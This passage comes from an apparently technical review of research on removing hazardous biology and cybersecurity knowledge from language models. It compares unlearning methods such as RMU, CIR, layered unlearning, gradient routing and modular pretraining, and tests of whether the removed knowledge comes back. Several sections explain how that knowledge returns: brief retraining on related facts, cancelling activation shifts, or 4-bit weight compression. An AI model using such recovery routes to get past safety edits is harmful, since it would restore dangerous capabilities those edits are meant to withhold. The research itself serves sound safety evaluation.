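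These results fit the inference from the cosine arithmetic, because performance tends to drop more on text close to the forget set. But the distances come from a different model and measure differences in the text's meaning, so they are not evidence about angles between features in Llama or Qwen. Su and colleagues did not test RMU or any hazardous topic.

### Questions that mix dangerous and benign material

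A model that keeps its benign knowledge may still fail to use it when a question mentions something hazardous. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale et al., 2025) gives the example of a user asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. This is an ordinary medical question, but Botox is a botulinum toxin, which can also be used as a weapon. Most benchmarks avoid such cases by making the forget and retain questions very different from each other.

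Hu and colleagues paired questions about hazardous biology or chemistry with questions from college subjects such as astronomy or sociology, and put each pair to Zephyr-7B together after unlearning. They scored each response by the share of words from the original model's answer to the college question that reappeared in the same order. With gradient ascent, the score was 0.234 for the college question alone and 0.056 for the joined questions. For all five unlearning methods, the score was more than two-thirds lower when the questions were joined.

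The drop probably exaggerates the problem. There is no comparable score for the original model, which would presumably also repeat less of its earlier answer when it has two questions to answer. Four of the five methods also left the model close to incoherent. Their answers to the college questions had perplexities of 69 to 447 under the original model, compared with 1.4 for the original model's own answers. The fifth method, SCRUB, trains a copy of the model to differ from the original on the forget set and match it on the retain set. It left the model much more coherent, with a perplexity of 2.4, but the model's score still fell from 0.334 to 0.104.

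In a second test, which is easier to interpret, Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in ordinary MMLU questions with a term common in the forget set. In their example, the name of a viral enzyme appears among the possible answers to an algebra question. The new option should be easy to rule out, but with RMU, accuracy fell from 61.0 to 49.7 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed with gradient ascent or SCRUB.

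The RMU model evidently retained the knowledge needed for many of these questions, because it answered them correctly without the inserted term. It seems a single hazardous word can scramble the activations. Clamping SAE features may have the same weakness. A virologist would notice little difference between a model that has lost ordinary virology and one that fails whenever a question names a virus.

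### The same concept with different aims

In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built 2,583 closely matched pairs of harmful and benign examples, covering 68 concepts such as encryption and social engineering. Each example is a request with a response, and both examples in a pair use the same concept. They fine-tuned models on both halves, so that the models would respond to either kind of request, and then tried to make them unlearn only the harmful half.

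Another language model rated the responses for harmfulness and helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Kale and Harris call the average helpfulness minus the average harmfulness "contextual separation". The table includes two reference models that did not undergo unlearning, one trained only on the benign half and the other on the benign half and refusals to the harmful requests.

| Version of the model | Harmfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | Helpfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | Separation, Llama-3.1-8B | Separation, Qwen-2.5-3B |
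|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Benign half and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

RMU achieved the best separation of the four unlearning methods in both models, but only about 50% of that achieved by the reference model, which never trained on the harmful half. The reference model's result shows that high separation is possible for these concepts, but that model may still contain harmful knowledge, since the ratings depend on what a model writes, not on everything it has learned. Even the original Llama scored only 0.08 for harmfulness, probably because it already refused many of the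 requests.

RMU did better in larger models, with a separation of 0.26 in the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, 0.37 at 7 billion and 0.53 at 32 billion. The original models also improved, from 0.22 to 0.38, but RMU's lead over them grew from 0.04 to 0.15. Larger models may therefore be easier to edit selectively, although these figures come from a single family of models.

Some concepts were much easier to separate than others. In Llama, encryption, social engineering and telecommunications were the three easiest to separate with all four methods, and automation was always among the three hardest. In the smallest Qwen model, automation was among the three easiest with three of the methods. If separability depended only on the concepts, the rankings should be similar in both models. Each model may have its own pattern of entanglement, and if so, an engineer would have to measure it for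 the model at hand.

The benchmark is less informative about catastrophic risks. Kale and Harris left out inherently malicious activities such as explicit bioterrorism, so most of the harms are closer to fraud and disinformation. The harmful responses came from an older OpenAI model than the benign ones, so a method could partly separate the two by style. The edits also only had to undo recent fine-tuning, which may be easier than removing older knowledge.

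### Biology compared with cybersecurity

The WMDP results suggest that the damage in biology was concentrated in the closest subject, while the damage in computing was less complete but spread further. Virology accuracy fell to about chance in both models, while college biology fell by less than 7 points. In computer security, Zephyr kept about two-thirds of its margin over guessing and Yi kept about a third, but Yi also lost 15 points in college computer science. The two MMLU computing subjects have only 100 questions each, so differences of a few points could be random.

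A later method also did better on biology. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) identifies directions that are common across text and keeps the edit away from them, so that it targets only what is specific to the unwanted facts. After attempts to restore the knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B, the method lowered WMDP accuracy 30 times as much as the best earlier method on biology and 6 times as much on cybersecurity. The larger gain on biology fits the idea that less of the knowledge behind cyberattacks is specific to them, but the ratios also depend on how well the earlier method did in each field, so they don't measure entanglement directly.

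The questions may explain this. In the first version of WMDP, 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions asked the model to read assembly code, work out what a function does or interpret network traffic. Programmers use the same skills to fix bugs, and analysts use them to defend networks. Hazardous biology questions are more often about particular organisms and laboratory methods, and a model could lose that knowledge without getting worse at the rest of biology.

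However, biology and cybersecurity have not been tested equally thoroughly. *ConceptGuard* has more pairs on cybersecurity than on any other concept but excludes the most dangerous biology. The controlled experiment by Wybitul and colleagues covers only biology and doesn't separate hazardous biology from the rest. Showing whether cybersecurity is more entangled with benign knowledge than biology is would require the same experiment with code as the forget set.

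### Edits that avoid benign directions

If shared directions cause the damage, an edit could leave those directions unchanged. Ronchetti tested this idea on dual-use concepts with Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, which finds the main directions in a model's activations on benign questions and restricts the edit to directions perpendicular to them. This extends the protective option in the cosine example to many directions.

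Ronchetti examined the inputs to one set of attention weights in the last quarter of the layers of four models with three to four billion parameters. On average, 8 per cent of the dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation on benign questions, which left 92 per cent free for such an edit. But these free dimensions are only useful if they contain the hazardous knowledge.

The edit used hazardous cybersecurity text. The table gives the results for the version that fine-tunes the model while protecting 95 per cent of the benign variation. Compliance is the share of harmful *ConceptGuard* requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

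| Model | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after | Compliance with harmful requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% | 22.5% → 3.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% | 30.6% → 23.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% | 98.8% → 99.6% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% | 78.0% → 66.9% |

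After the edit, the models still answered at least 99.8 per cent of the benign requests. But in three of the four models, the edit barely changed the knowledge that WMDP measures. Qwen became much more likely to refuse harmful requests, yet it answered WMDP's multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. SmolLM3 almost never refused before the edit and didn't start refusing afterwards. Ronchetti concludes that the edit mainly strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse.

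Granite lost much of its hazardous knowledge, but it lost general knowledge too. Protecting 99 per cent of the benign variation instead of 95 raised its MMLU score after the edit from 32.3 to 43.3 per cent, but also raised its WMDP score from 28.1 to 33.3 per cent. A second version of the method, which changes the weights in a single calculation, showed the same trade-off. In Gemma, protecting 90 per cent of the variation lowered the WMDP score to 35.0 per cent and the MMLU score to 49.6 per cent. With 99 per cent protected, the scores were 40.1 and 56.5 per cent, close to the original model's.

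This is what one would see if much of the hazardous knowledge used the same directions as benign knowledge. Another possible explanation is that the facts are stored in earlier layers, since the edit changed only one kind of weight in the last quarter of the layers. The benign tests are also fairly lenient, because a model can answer a request and still get it wrong. Ronchetti gives no separate MMLU score for computer security, where the damage is most likely, and no comparison with RMU.

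*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does include that comparison for a related method, which also restricts its edits to directions that retained text, here general Wikipedia text, uses little. In both Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, the method lowered accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity further than RMU did and kept MMLU accuracy slightly higher. Choosing edit directions this way can therefore improve on RMU's trade-off. It is harder to tell from an average MMLU score whether the method also preserves virology knowledge.

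When removing dangerous knowledge also damages benign knowledge, a developer may still be able to choose which users are affected. Li and colleagues propose giving ordinary users the edited model and letting approved researchers use the original through the developer's interface. Vaccine researchers would keep access to a model with its virology knowledge intact. The developer would have to verify who those researchers are and what they intend to do, and could never release the original weights.

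## Whether unlearned knowledge comes back

A developer who releases a model's weights needs an edit that removes dangerous knowledge rather than just suppressing it. A low WMDP score right after the edit doesn't distinguish removal from suppression, because the model scores near chance in both cases.

If an edit has only suppressed a fact, the model may answer correctly again after a change that carries no information about that fact, whereas it has to relearn a fact that the edit has removed.

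Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turn this into a definition. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but imagine a world in which it was 1949 and someone trained and edited the same model there. If the edit removes the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two worlds. In symbols,

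$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights before the edit and $U(\theta)$ the weights after it. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

### Testing on held-out facts

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so researchers instead retrain the model and see how quickly the knowledge returns. But retraining on the forget set teaches the model those facts again, and it is unclear how fast recovery must be to count as evidence of hidden knowledge.

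Deeb and Roger avoided both problems by retraining on some of the unlearned facts and testing on others. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Retraining on one group can't teach a model the other, so if the model starts answering questions about the held-out group, it must have had that knowledge in its weights already. The edit covered both groups, so if it works by blocking answers of a certain kind, undoing the block for some facts can undo it for the rest.

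They tested Llama 3 8B on four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, WMDP questions with little overlap, and birth years for invented people. Each set had five groups of 157 facts. They unlearned all five groups, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained text, and training on wrong answers. The main results come from edits that lowered the model's accuracy on retained material by at most 5 per cent.

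The recovery rate is the edited model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from the model's original training, this rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. It slightly overstates recovery because accuracy includes lucky guesses. For example, if the original model scores 60 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means that the edited model regained about four-fifths of the original model's margin over guessing.

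Applying RMU more strongly did not stop unlearned knowledge from coming back. Deeb and Roger applied it so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25 per cent, yet accuracy on the held-out years was still high after retraining.

The result was different for the invented birth years, which Deeb and Roger had to teach the model first. Two of the three methods brought the recovery rate below 35 per cent, close to the lowest possible value, but RMU's rate was still high. Knowledge from recent fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than older knowledge. This matters for the localization experiments that used newly taught facts, although some of the personal data in LACUNA resurfaced too.

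A control model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2 per cent on the held-out group after the same retraining, so the facts were close to independent. WMDP questions share more background knowledge and are less certain to be independent.

The test can prove that knowledge was suppressed but not that it was removed, because if unlearning suppressed each fact through a separate mechanism, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as coding, because practice on one task helps with others. This is a serious limitation for cybersecurity, because much of WMDP's cybersecurity section tests skills.

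### When forgetting is reversible

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, which first appeared in 2025, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could predict if forgetting would reverse. They classified edits by whether knowledge meant to be kept also collapsed and whether brief retraining restored what was lost. A single unlearning request usually caused a modest drop in performance that retraining reversed.

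A series of 100 requests did far more damage. The table shows the accuracy of Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, on scientific abstracts and code after gradient ascent at two strengths.

| Stage | Forget set, moderate edit | Retain set, moderate edit | Forget set, aggressive edit | Retain set, aggressive edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9% | 65.5% | 78.9% | 65.5% |
| After unlearning | 9.1% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
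| After retraining | 80.0% | 65.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

Both edits seemed to have wrecked the model, but only the aggressive one had done lasting damage. The model's activations showed the difference before any retraining. For each layer $i$, Xu and colleagues located the activations in the plane of the original model's two main directions of variation. They then averaged the shift over all $L$ layers:

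$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert p_i^{\text{edited}} - p_i^{\text{original}} \rVert_2.$$

On forget-set text, the average shift was about 12 after the moderate edit and 133 after the aggressive one. A small shift suggests that most of the model's internal structure is intact and that the problem lies closer to the output.

This experiment retrained the model on the forget set itself, so some of the recovery on that set may be new learning. Accuracy even ended slightly above its original level. The recovery on the retain set is better evidence of suppression, because the retraining text did not include that material.

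Xu and colleagues also looked for edits that last without destroying the rest of the model. Their one candidate changes only the most influential weights. In one test it lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent, and retraining on unrelated text raised accuracy only to 31.5 per cent. They are right to call this only "seemingly irreversible". Retain-set accuracy was still 12 points below its original level after retraining, and retraining on unrelated text is a much weaker test than retraining on other facts from the forget set. In their main experiments, retraining on a small part of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

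### From biology to cybersecurity and back

Unlearning two subjects together can leave them linked, so that retraining on one brings back the other. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes removing hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B with a close relative of RMU. The method shifts the model's activations along the same fixed random direction on hazardous text from either field. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on hazardous text from one field and tested it on both.

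| Stage | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| After unlearning | 26.8% | 25.3% |
| After retraining on biology | 59.0% | 33.6% |
| After retraining on cybersecurity | 58.1% | 42.3% |

Retraining on cybersecurity restored the model's biology accuracy almost as fully as retraining on biology did, while retraining on biology restored a little under half of the lost cybersecurity accuracy. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia text restored neither, so further training alone does not explain the recovery.

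If the edit had removed separate clusters for biology and cybersecurity, retraining on one field should not have restored knowledge of the other, because text about cyberattacks contains few facts about pathogens. The results fit a single off-switch for both fields much better. The edit taught the model to shift its activations whenever it processed hazardous text, and retraining on either field weakened that response to both.

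Another test supports this. Dang and colleagues compared the edited model with the original to estimate the average shift in activations on biology text, then cancelled that shift. Cybersecurity accuracy rose to 41.2 per cent, close to its original level.

The unlearning method probably explains why retraining on one field restored knowledge of the other. Dang and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity at the same time, with the same random direction and in the same three layers, which makes a shared mechanism likely wherever the model stores the two kinds of knowledge. The result therefore doesn't show that the two fields overlap in the original model. One could test for overlap by unlearning the fields separately, with a different direction for each, and checking whether retraining on one still restores the other.

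The choice of direction matters. When Dang and colleagues replaced the random direction with one for truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal, retraining on cybersecurity left biology accuracy at 34 per cent or less. But cancelling the average shift raised it above 62 per cent in all three cases, so the models had kept knowledge that retraining failed to bring out. The researchers acknowledge that their method may only mask knowledge.

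### Adding more off-switches

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a shared off-switch, which they call an inhibitor, to explain Deeb and Roger's results. They reasoned that an edit would last longer if it created several inhibitors that would not all fail together.

Layered Unlearning divides the forget set into parts, such as A, B and C. It first unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C. It then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. The first stage has to create an inhibitor that affects A but not B or C. Retraining on C may disable the inhibitor from the final stage, but the one specific to A should continue to work. Retraining on A gets around this protection because every stage covers A.

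Qian and colleagues tested this with Zephyr-7B by retraining the model on one part of WMDP and testing it on another. They retrained it on either multiple-choice questions or ordinary text about the same material. The table averages the results for the three pairs of parts in each direction.

| Retrained on | Tested on | Retraining material | RMU | Layered RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later part | Earlier part | Questions | 41% | 30% |
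| Later part | Earlier part | Text | 47% | 41% |
| Earlier part | Later part | Questions | 44% | 47% |
| Earlier part | Later part | Text | 47% | 52% |

With questions, layering made the earlier parts much harder to recover, and accuracy on them stayed fairly close to guessing. More than a third of that advantage disappeared with ordinary text. Layering also made the later parts somewhat easier to recover, so the protection depends on which part of the forget set someone has.

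The method worked more evenly with SimNPO, which lowers the probability of the forget set's text instead of scrambling activations. With either kind of material, accuracy after retraining fell from about 51 to 42 per cent on average across all pairs. This is an improvement, but accuracy is still far above guessing.

Layered Unlearning also takes a lot of computation, and each stage needs careful tuning. With $k$ parts, the model has to distinguish $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of parts, which limits how many parts are practical. And if Qian and colleagues are right about how the method works, it makes knowledge harder to reach without removing it.

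### Compressing the weights

Knowledge can also return without any retraining. Developers often compress a finished model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 bits, to make it smaller and cheaper to run. Four bits allow only 16 values, so compression rounds each weight to the nearest one. This rounding adds no information about pathogens or cyberattacks, so if a model answers many more hazardous questions correctly after compression, the edit had left the knowledge in the weights. Developers who keep their weights private also face this risk, because they may compress the model themselves.

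Unlearning usually changes billions of weights by tiny amounts, and Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Forgetting That Sticks* that the effect occurs because rounding erases these changes. Across the methods they tested, the typical change was 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between neighbouring rounding levels.

Their results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. If rounding erased every change, the compressed unlearned model would be identical to a compressed copy of the original and would score just as well on hazardous questions. In most cases it scored far lower. The table shows accuracy before and after compression for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-3-8B. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of unwanted text relative to the original model. MANSU is the researchers' own method.

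| Method | WMDP biology, Llama | MMLU before compression, Llama | WMDP cybersecurity, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, uncompressed | 76.3% | 60.3% | 53.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0% → 31.0% | 23.5% | 36.0% → 37.7% |
| NPO | 44.3% → 42.3% | 56.3% | 36.0% → 39.3% |
| SimNPO | 25.0% → 25.0% | 29.5% | 27.0% → 40.3% |
| MANSU | 43.0% → 39.0% | 57.3% | 49.7% → 46.4% |

A small change can survive rounding if the weight was already close to the boundary between two levels. Suppose the levels are a distance $w$ apart, the weights are spread evenly between them, and an edit raises every weight by $\delta$, which is less than $w$. A share $\delta/w$ of the weights then crosses a boundary, and each of these moves by $w$. The average change after rounding is

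$$\frac{\delta}{w} \times w = \delta,$$

the same as before. Rounding makes the edit noisier without cancelling it on average, and a precisely tuned edit could suffer more from that noise than a crude one.

The reversal can still be large. SimNPO lost half its effect on Qwen's cybersecurity knowledge. Sadhu and colleagues also cite *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), which reported that up to 83 per cent of the forgotten knowledge returned after 4-bit compression.

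MANSU aims to prevent this by making fewer but larger changes. It first estimates which connections in the model contribute most to the answers on the forget set, and uses this to select ten MLP layers. Within those layers, it avoids the weights that matter most for retained text. After unlearning, it enlarges any change that is too small to survive rounding. In total, it changes about 3 per cent of the model's weights.

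With MANSU, accuracy on the forget set was lower after compression than before for both models on all four test sets. But the forgetting was often partial. Before compression, Qwen's cybersecurity accuracy had fallen by only 4 points. On Llama's biology questions, NPO did nearly as well as MANSU, and its forgetting also persisted after compression.

Sadhu and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence that MANSU removes knowledge. They gave every connection $e$ in the original circuit a score $s_e$ for its contribution to the forget-set answers, before and after the edit, and calculated

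$$\text{CAD} = \frac{\sum_e \lvert s_e^{\text{before}} - s_e^{\text{after}} \rvert}{\sum_e \lvert s_e^{\text{before}} \rvert}.$$

A value near zero means that the circuit works as it did before. MANSU scored 1.14 on Llama's biology questions, compared with 0.74 when the researchers applied the same method to randomly chosen layers. Applying it to random layers also caused less forgetting and lowered MMLU accuracy more, which is evidence that the selected layers matter.

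A high score shows only that the circuit has changed. SimNPO scored even higher, at 1.43, while ruining the model's general knowledge. MANSU caused much less change outside the circuit, so its edit was more precise. The main experiments tested only whether the edit survives compression, so they don't show whether it would survive retraining.

### Leaving shared knowledge alone

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* provides the best evidence that an edit can survive retraining on related facts. It argues that most unlearning damages general knowledge that the unwanted facts depend on, so retraining on other facts repairs that knowledge and makes the unwanted facts available again.

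Sondej and Yang calculated the weight changes that would make a small Llama model forget that Paris is the capital of France. The same changes would also weaken its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain, by 84 per cent as much. Much of the effect of these changes is therefore on what the two facts have in common, such as the idea of a capital.

CIR filters out this common part before it changes the weights. An ordinary update to a weight matrix combines the activation $a$ entering the module with a gradient $g$, which indicates how the module's output should change. CIR finds the directions $p_1, \dots, p_k$ that are most common in the activations across the forget set, including their average, and removes them:

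$$a' = a - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (a \cdot p_j)\,p_j.$$

It treats the gradients in the same way and calculates the update from what is left.

Sondej and Yang also examined 50 unlearning runs to see how damage affects durability. In each run, they recorded the model's WMDP accuracy when its prediction error on retained text had risen by 0.1 per cent, and then continued unlearning. Retraining reversed much of the later forgetting but did not raise accuracy above the recorded level. They chose the 0.1 per cent limit by trial and error, so it may not apply to other models. Still, the pattern could explain why so little of the unlearning lasted in Deeb and Roger's experiments, which allowed much more damage.

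The main test followed Deeb and Roger's design. Sondej and Yang unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity facts in Llama-3.1-8B, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. They stopped CIR when the model's prediction error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 per cent. Under the same limit, neither of the two older methods they tested lowered accuracy by more than about one point, so they let those methods raise the error 30 times as much. Even then, accuracy after retraining was much lower with CIR.

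The paper's comparisons are hard to interpret because they are ratios, which can become huge when the older method barely reduces accuracy. Different versions of the paper give different figures, with CIR reducing biology accuracy by up to 80 times as much as the best older method. The absolute scores are more modest for a simpler version of CIR that does not train on retained text, which left accuracy after retraining at 51 per cent on biology and 41 per cent on cybersecurity. The full version did better, and in biology it came close to what the researchers consider ideal.

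Some of the remaining accuracy may come from guessing. The correct answer was the longest option in 52 per cent of the cybersecurity questions on which retraining improved accuracy, compared with 14 per cent of the others. A model can learn that pattern without recovering any knowledge of cyberattacks.

Sondej and Yang's explanation of why unlearning reverses makes feature clustering look less helpful for removal. Editing a whole cluster of virology features would damage ordinary virology knowledge as well as the hazardous kind. If Sondej and Yang are right, retraining that repairs the ordinary knowledge could also bring back the hazardous knowledge, making the edit easier to reverse.

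Because CIR is so precise, an edit to one statement of a fact may miss others. In the small Llama model, the changes for the English sentence about Paris had only 16 per cent as much effect on the Russian version and 4 per cent as much on the Portuguese one. The main test covered only 112 questions on biology and 165 on cybersecurity. Removing all the dangerous knowledge in either field would mean unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and Sondej and Yang note that the existing collections of hazardous text are mostly benign. Experts would have to write better collections, and publishing them would be dangerous.

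## Confining knowledge to a removable part during training

The edits described so far change a finished model, in which ordinary training has already mixed dangerous knowledge with benign knowledge. Gradient routing is meant to keep the two apart from the start by confining what the model learns from a chosen field to a part that the developer can later delete.

For each piece of text, training calculates a gradient, which specifies how each weight should change to improve the model's predictions. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that blocks parts of this gradient according to a label on the text.

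### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, which Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. The method reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the target field, then treats each training text according to its label. If the target is biology, the rules are as follows.

| Training text | Part of the network that makes the prediction | Weights that the text updates |
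|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All of it | Only the set-aside weights |
| Confidently labelled as something else | All except the set-aside part | All except the set-aside weights |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | All of it | All weights |

When training on biology text, the model can use everything it has learned, but training changes only the set-aside weights. Training on text confidently classified as not about biology teaches the rest of the model to work without those weights. At the end of training, the developer zeroes the set-aside weights.

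The version Cloud and colleagues tested blocks gradients as they flow back through the activations, which also distorts updates to earlier layers. Selective gradient masking calculates the full gradient and then discards the part for protected weights, so the remaining updates are the same as in ordinary training.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia with biology as the target, as in Wybitul and colleagues' experiment. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. They used Wikipedia's automatic topic classifier to label biology articles, then treated a random tenth of the other articles as confidently not biology and the rest as unlabelled.

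For comparison, they trained models on filtered data. A weak filter left out the biology articles, and a strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The table shows the share of its training compute that an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text equally well, so a low figure for biology means little biology knowledge is left.

| Training method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General knowledge |
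|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Weak filter | 4–5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4–5% | 33% | 115% |

The filtered models exceed 100 per cent on general knowledge because they trained for as many steps as the ordinary model, but more of those steps were on general subjects.

Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter. Its effect on general knowledge was equivalent to losing 5 or 6 per cent of the training compute (the paper gives both figures). It damaged knowledge of adjacent subjects much less than the strict filter did, but much more than the weak one.

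Shilov and colleagues conclude that masking offers the best trade-off. At any given prediction error on the other subjects, the masked model had a higher error on biology than either filtered model. However, this comparison uses the finished masked model but less-trained versions of the weakly filtered one. Between the finished models, the choice is less clear, because the weakly filtered model knew far more about the adjacent subjects and almost as little about biology. The researchers expect the small amount of biology that a filter misses to matter more in frontier models, which can learn from very few examples.

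To test whether the biology was really gone, they trained each model further on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million tokens of biology. The masked and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million, and the weakly filtered one needed 85 million. Ninety-two million is about two-thirds of the biology tokens in the original training data, so the masked model apparently had to learn much of the subject again.

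Some of this resistance could reflect the masked model's weaker general knowledge, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the masked model's. The masked model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one, but it recovered faster at first, which suggests that masking had only suppressed some of the biology knowledge. RMU is also a weak baseline for this test, and the experiment didn't include methods designed to withstand retraining, such as CIR.

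Confining biology to such a small part of the network also weakens the model's grasp of biology before that part is deleted. The complete model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model after 15 per cent of its training, which is a problem for a developer who wants to give approved researchers the complete model and everyone else the reduced one. A looser version, with a larger set-aside part and some shared weights, raised the figure to 70 per cent. After the deletion, however, it kept as much biology as an ordinary model learns in 12 per cent of its training, compared with 1 per cent for the stricter version.

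### A core and four modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for serving different users from one model. The method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a separate module of extra neurons for each sensitive field. The main model has modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stands in for specialised or proprietary code. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

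The modules sit beside the MLP in each layer. If $E_1$ is the core MLP and $E_2, \dots, E_5$ are the modules, the output for an input $h$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} m_i\,E_i(h),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if a component is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

When the main model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, while the rest of the model learns from it only half the time. When the model trains on general text, the core always learns. One time in five, a randomly chosen module also takes part, so that the core learns to work with modules on or off.

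GRAM therefore allows dangerous text to change the core, while selective gradient masking prevents labelled text from doing so. This makes the complete model better at the sensitive fields, but more of the knowledge can remain in the core when a module is removed.

### What the compute ratio measures

Roland and colleagues report their results as a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary baseline trained on all the data. Let $\ell(M, D)$ be the prediction error of model $M$ on text from field $D$, and let $L_D^{-1}(\ell)$ be the number of training steps the baseline needed to reach error $\ell$ on that field. The ratio is then

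$$\text{CR}(M, D) = \frac{L_D^{-1}\bigl(\ell(M, D)\bigr)}{L_D^{-1}\bigl(\ell(M_{\text{baseline}}, D)\bigr)}.$$

Suppose the baseline trained for 100,000 steps. If a model without its virology module predicts virology text as well as the baseline did after 60,000 steps, its ratio is 0.6. Ideally, the ratio is at least 1 for everything the model should keep and 0 for everything it should lose.

Models improve quickly at the start of training and slowly later on, so a large difference in steps can correspond to a small difference in error. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that 40 per cent of the knowledge has gone. If the error fell in proportion to $s^{-0.1}$, where $s$ is the number of steps, that ratio would mean an error only about 5 per cent above the baseline's.

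Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on a model with 26 million parameters, trained on children's stories about 48 topics, four of which had modules. They compared GRAM with three other methods. The first, filtering, required a separate model for each combination of topics. The second trains a core model on general text only and then adds a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights, for each topic. The third, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

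| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were close to those of filtering in every column. But even the filtered models had a ratio of 0.78 on topics they had never trained on, because most of what helps a model predict a story about aliens also appears in other stories.

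### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of the four sensitive fields. The general data included papers in the same format as the sensitive ones, so that the modules' learning of that format would not be mistaken for knowledge of the sensitive fields.

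Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five filtered models. Four of these each kept a different sensitive field, and the fifth kept none. GRAM had roughly the same compute ratios as the filtered models on general text, the fields it kept and the fields it removed, but it needed one training run instead of five.

LoRA did about as well as GRAM here, so gradient routing was not essential when every text was labelled correctly. A developer could instead train a filtered model and add the sensitive knowledge afterwards. GRAM was better when the researchers switched on all four modules. Its virology ratio was the same as with the virology module alone, whereas the LoRA model became worse in every field when all its adapters were on. A single GRAM model with four modules offers 16 combinations of modules switched on or off.

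To check whether the removed knowledge was still in the weights, Roland and colleagues retrained each model on text from the removed fields. They used about half a million tokens per field (1.3 per cent of what the model had originally trained on), repeated them up to 200 times, and took the best result from any point in the retraining. GRAM and LoRA resisted retraining about as well as the filtered models did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect.

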